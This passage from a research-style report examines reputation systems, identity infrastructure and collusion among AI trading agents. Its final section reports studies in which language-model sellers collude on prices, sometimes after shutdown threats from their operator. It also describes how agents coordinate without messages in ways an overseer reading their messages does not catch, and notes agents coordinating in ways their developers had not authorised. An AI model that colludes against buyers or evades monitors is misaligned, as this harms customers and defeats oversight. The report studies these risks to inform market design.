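The replicator dynamics simulation started with equal shares of the six models and ran for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models died out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the shares of the less cooperative models fell, especially GPT-4o's, and the remaining population cooperated almost completely. This is encouraging, but the simulation could only change the shares of six existing models. It never introduced an agent built to exploit the others, and universal defection remained an equilibrium under every mechanism.

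Mediators and contracts can deter some lies too. A mediator that carries out an agent's promise leaves the agent no chance to break it. Escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until delivery, works similarly. But contracts and escrow, like staked warrants, can deter false descriptions only if somebody can establish the truth.

### Infrastructure for agents

Outside a laboratory game, agents need shared systems to identify one another, enforce agreements and report harm. Chan, Wei and colleagues call such systems "agent infrastructure" in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). They compare training an agent to behave well with training a driver, and agent infrastructure with traffic lights and speed cameras.

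Several of their proposals correspond to terms in the inequality. Identity binding links an agent to a legally responsible person or company, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. An agent ID would identify a particular running copy of an agent and carry certified information about it, such as which tools it can use. Together, identity binding and agent IDs could stop a liar from escaping its record. Commitment devices would enforce agreements, and incident reports would help others learn of a lie.

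Chan and colleagues also propose rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions and so could remove the gain from an exposed lie. In the seller example, no detection probability could deter lying at δ = 0.5, but if exposure also cancels the gain, honesty is the better strategy once q reaches 0.6. A company can also use rollbacks on its own, whereas an agent ID helps only if other parties recognise it.

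How much a designer can impose depends on the kind of market. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) distinguish markets built on purpose from those that arise spontaneously, and markets sealed off from the human economy from those that trade freely with it. They expect a large, spontaneous and open agent economy unless people intervene. The owner of a purpose-built market can require deposits and registered identities from the start. But operators who dislike an open market's rules can take their agents elsewhere, so maintaining strict rules there requires cooperation between markets.

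### What exists in late 2026

Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, reports that developers have largely converged on MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for connecting them to one another. Many approaches to identity and delegation still compete, with no clear winner, so agents have no widely used way to prove whom they represent. Edwards runs companies in this field, but the comparison uses public data on downloads and software development, which often don't match the publicity.

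Web Bot Auth, from the internet company Cloudflare, is the most downloaded identity system. It shows which agent is making a request, but not whom the agent acts for or what that person has authorised. In November, the Linux Foundation (2026) took on the Agent Name Service, an open standard that verifies agents using the domain names and certificates that websites already use. Eleven organisations support it, but that is weak evidence of how many agents will adopt it.

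Payment systems are also divided. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because there probably won't be a single winner. According to poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP*, UCP and ACP handle shopping and payment, while Visa's TAP proves an agent's identity. The site promotes Poppy, another protocol, which records what a customer has allowed an agent to do. None of these functions shows whether a seller's claims are true.

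Agents already use escrow with each other. *Where anyone was rated*, a dashboard from the data company ASPERN, counted 17,872 escrows between agents on the Cardano blockchain from June 2025 to early December 2026, of which 154 were still open. These counts don't show how often escrow prevented or settled a dispute.

### A reputation registry that anyone can use

The clearest test of reputation among real agents is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries on blockchains. Its identity and reputation registries opened on Ethereum in January 2026 and soon after on BNB Smart Chain and Base. Anyone can register an agent or rate one. The standard also defines a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but that registry had not launched on the main networks by mid-May.

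Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating up to 13 May. They flagged reviewers as likely Sybil identities when their first funds came from the same account.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service to contact | 3% | 4% | 15% |
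| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Shared funding doesn't prove common control, since one exchange account can fund many unrelated people. But other evidence also suggests that few ratings reflect real dealings. Depending on the network, 98.7% to 100% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that a purchase there would normally require.

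The way the registry combines ratings makes false ones powerful. It takes a simple average and accepts enormous numbers, so a single extreme rating can outweigh any number of honest ones. Even with a maximum of 100, raising an average from m to a target τ takes only

k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

perfect ratings, rounded up, where n is the number of existing ratings. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more to reach 90, which would cost less than three cents on Base. The median agent needed only one. A seller that can repair its rating this cheaply has little to lose from an exposed lie.

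The only rule against self-promotion bars an agent's owner or operator from rating it. An owner can evade this by opening another account. Registered identities are also transferable tokens, so an owner can sell an agent's name and record.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting each reviewer's influence, grouping reviewers by who funds them, and tying ratings to proven payments or tasks. Proof of payment would offer limited protection, because a dishonest seller can pay itself from a second account and lose only the transaction fee. They also recommend that reviewers post a deposit that grows with their influence and forfeit it if a dispute shows the rating to be false, which addresses this problem better.

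ASPERN's figures from early December suggest that ratings still come from few raters. It counted 2.36 million registrations across all the networks it covers, but 92% of rated agents had only one rater, and ten accounts had written 34% of all ratings. Its counts cover more networks than the earlier study did, so comparing the two can't show whether manipulation has grown.

*AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments, points out that a reputation score does not limit how much money a buyer risks by trusting it. Limiting purchases from little-known sellers would lower g, the gain from a lie. At δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, a new name must cost 6.7 to deter a lie when g is 3, but only 2.2 when g is 1.

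*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) tests the other system, Cairn, in simulations of lying and collusion and in a production case study. Agents consult Cairn before using a tool or service and submit ratings with evidence afterwards. Recent ratings count for more, and a score based on few ratings stays close to neutral. For example, if every service began with one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one, a single real good rating would produce a score of 67% instead of 100%.

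### Guarantees and a platform's own incentives

Human marketplaces often add a guarantee to their ratings. In a 2016 paper, Xiang Hui and colleagues studied eBay's promise to refund buyers whose goods never arrived or didn't match the description. After the promise took effect, sellers with a top-rated badge could charge only a smaller premium, but sellers' quality improved and low-quality sellers left at a higher rate. The researchers estimated that the guarantee raised the total benefit to buyers and sellers by 2.9%.

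In the inequality, the guarantee raised E but lowered part of L, because buyers with a right to a refund have less reason to pay more for a good reputation. On eBay, the guarantee and reputation together still worked better than reputation alone. This result comes from people selling mostly physical goods. Buyers of an AI agent's advice or research may find it much harder to prove that what they received didn't match the description.

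Somebody must also have a reason to enforce the rules. Suppose a platform takes 10% of sales and one dishonest seller brings in $1,000 a month. If the platform expels the seller and its customers spend only $800 of that with other sellers, the platform loses $20 a month in fees. It gains from the expulsion only if the seller's lies were driving away more than $200 a month in other sales. The buyers' own losses don't enter this calculation, though they could be far larger. The platform has a stronger reason to act if it guarantees purchases and must pay for refunds that it can't recover from the seller.

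Enforcement also gives the platform power over honest sellers, because whoever decides which ratings are fake can erase a seller's reputation. Applying Xiong and colleagues' filter on Base would leave most rated agents with no ratings, including any honest agents whose customers shared a source of funds. If buyers then dealt only with rated sellers, those agents would be in the same position as newcomers. Letting each buyer choose a filter would spread this power, but buyers would then disagree about which sellers deserved trust.

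Tying identities to operators also threatens privacy. Chan and colleagues note that the link can be kept private. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose a name only to authorised parties, such as a court, or confirm only that a real person is responsible. Operators would then have to trust the intermediary to keep the records safe. Publishing proof of payment is another risk because it shows which accounts bought from which sellers. Anyone who connects an account to a person can then see that person's purchases.

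### When agents keep their promises to each other

The main objection to building these features is that they also help agents keep harmful promises. Suppose two sellers agree to keep prices high. Each earns 3 while the agreement holds and 1 when they compete, and a seller that breaks the agreement earns 5 once. These are the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, so the agreement can last when δ is at least 1/2, however much buyers lose. Longer relationships, visible prices and lasting identities all make it easier to punish a seller that breaks the agreement.

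In the traveller's dilemma in *CoopEval*, full cooperation means that both sellers choose the highest price, which is good for them and bad for any customers. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can harm others and recommend using their results with caution.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model sellers would collude. Five sellers and five buyers traded a metal for 30 rounds. Each unit was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, which made the competitive price $90. In most conditions, sellers could message one another. Some sellers also received a message from their chief executive threatening to shut them down if their profit margins were too low. In other conditions, sellers knew that an overseer was reading their messages and that collusion could cost them their trading licence.

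| Condition, with GPT-4.1 sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Messages made sellers' plans more cooperative and their asking prices higher and more alike. Their effect on trade prices is less certain, because the average price with messages was barely above the competitive level and its margin of error extended below it. Pressure for profit had a much clearer effect. Even so, none of these groups earned more than sellers without messages, because high asking prices led to fewer trades. Dividing profit by the margin on each trade suggests roughly 79 trades per session without messages, 43 with them and 23 under pressure. Collusion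 can therefore hurt buyers without benefiting sellers.

During 2026, AI agents under test also coordinated with one another in ways that their developers had not authorised.

One reply to the objection is to monitor what agents tell each other. The overseer in the auctions reduced prices when sellers were under no special pressure, but made almost no difference when the chief executive demanded higher margins. Sellers can also coordinate without messages, for instance by lowering their asking prices one cent to signal that they won't compete seriously. Monitoring therefore has to cover prices and the instructions operators give their agents, as well as conversations.

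Another proposal is to break up the relationships that support collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports small pilot tests of this with GPT-6 Luna. In a market with two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged $1.93. Sellers formed a stable agreement in three of five markets and priced above the monopoly level in the other two. Replacing a seller with a new copy ended the agreement but raised prices, because new sellers started near the highest price their instructions mentioned.

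The same pilots tested the auction market. After the researchers erased sellers' memories, the sellers read the public record of trades and kept charging the last price. Only one session had reached a price clearly above the competitive level, so this is weak evidence that collusion survives a loss of memory. It does show how agents can learn a pricing convention from a public record without having helped create it.

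Mixing models from different developers may not make collusion harder. In the auctions, groups of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers traded at $89.37 on average, between the $91.44 of all-GPT groups and the $88.63 of all-Claude groups. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that mixing models didn't change the average level of collusion, but did change which seller set the price, whether the market settled and who received the extra profit.

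Designers have more control over agreements that need an enforcer. A platform can offer contracts and mediators for delivery and accurate descriptions but refuse to enforce agreements on price. This refusal won't stop a price agreement that rests only on repeated dealings, because that agreement doesn't need the platform's support. Deposits on claims carry less risk of collusion, because they commit sellers to buyers and not to one another. For a planned extension of their market with warrants, Lei and colleagues predict that sellers' free announcements to one another will carry no information as long as buyers purchase everything on offer. In their theory, sellers can collude through announcements only when they have to compete for limited demand.

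The law is another deterrent. Chan and colleagues argue that identity binding would make it easier to apply existing laws to agents' dealings, so an operator whose agents fixed prices could face a penalty. But someone would first have to detect the collusion, and honesty ratings won't reveal it, because a buyer who pays $96 for metal that would cost $90 in a competitive market still receives exactly what the seller described. Finding the overcharge requires comparing prices with costs across many sellers, which a regulator or platform can do more easily than any single buyer.
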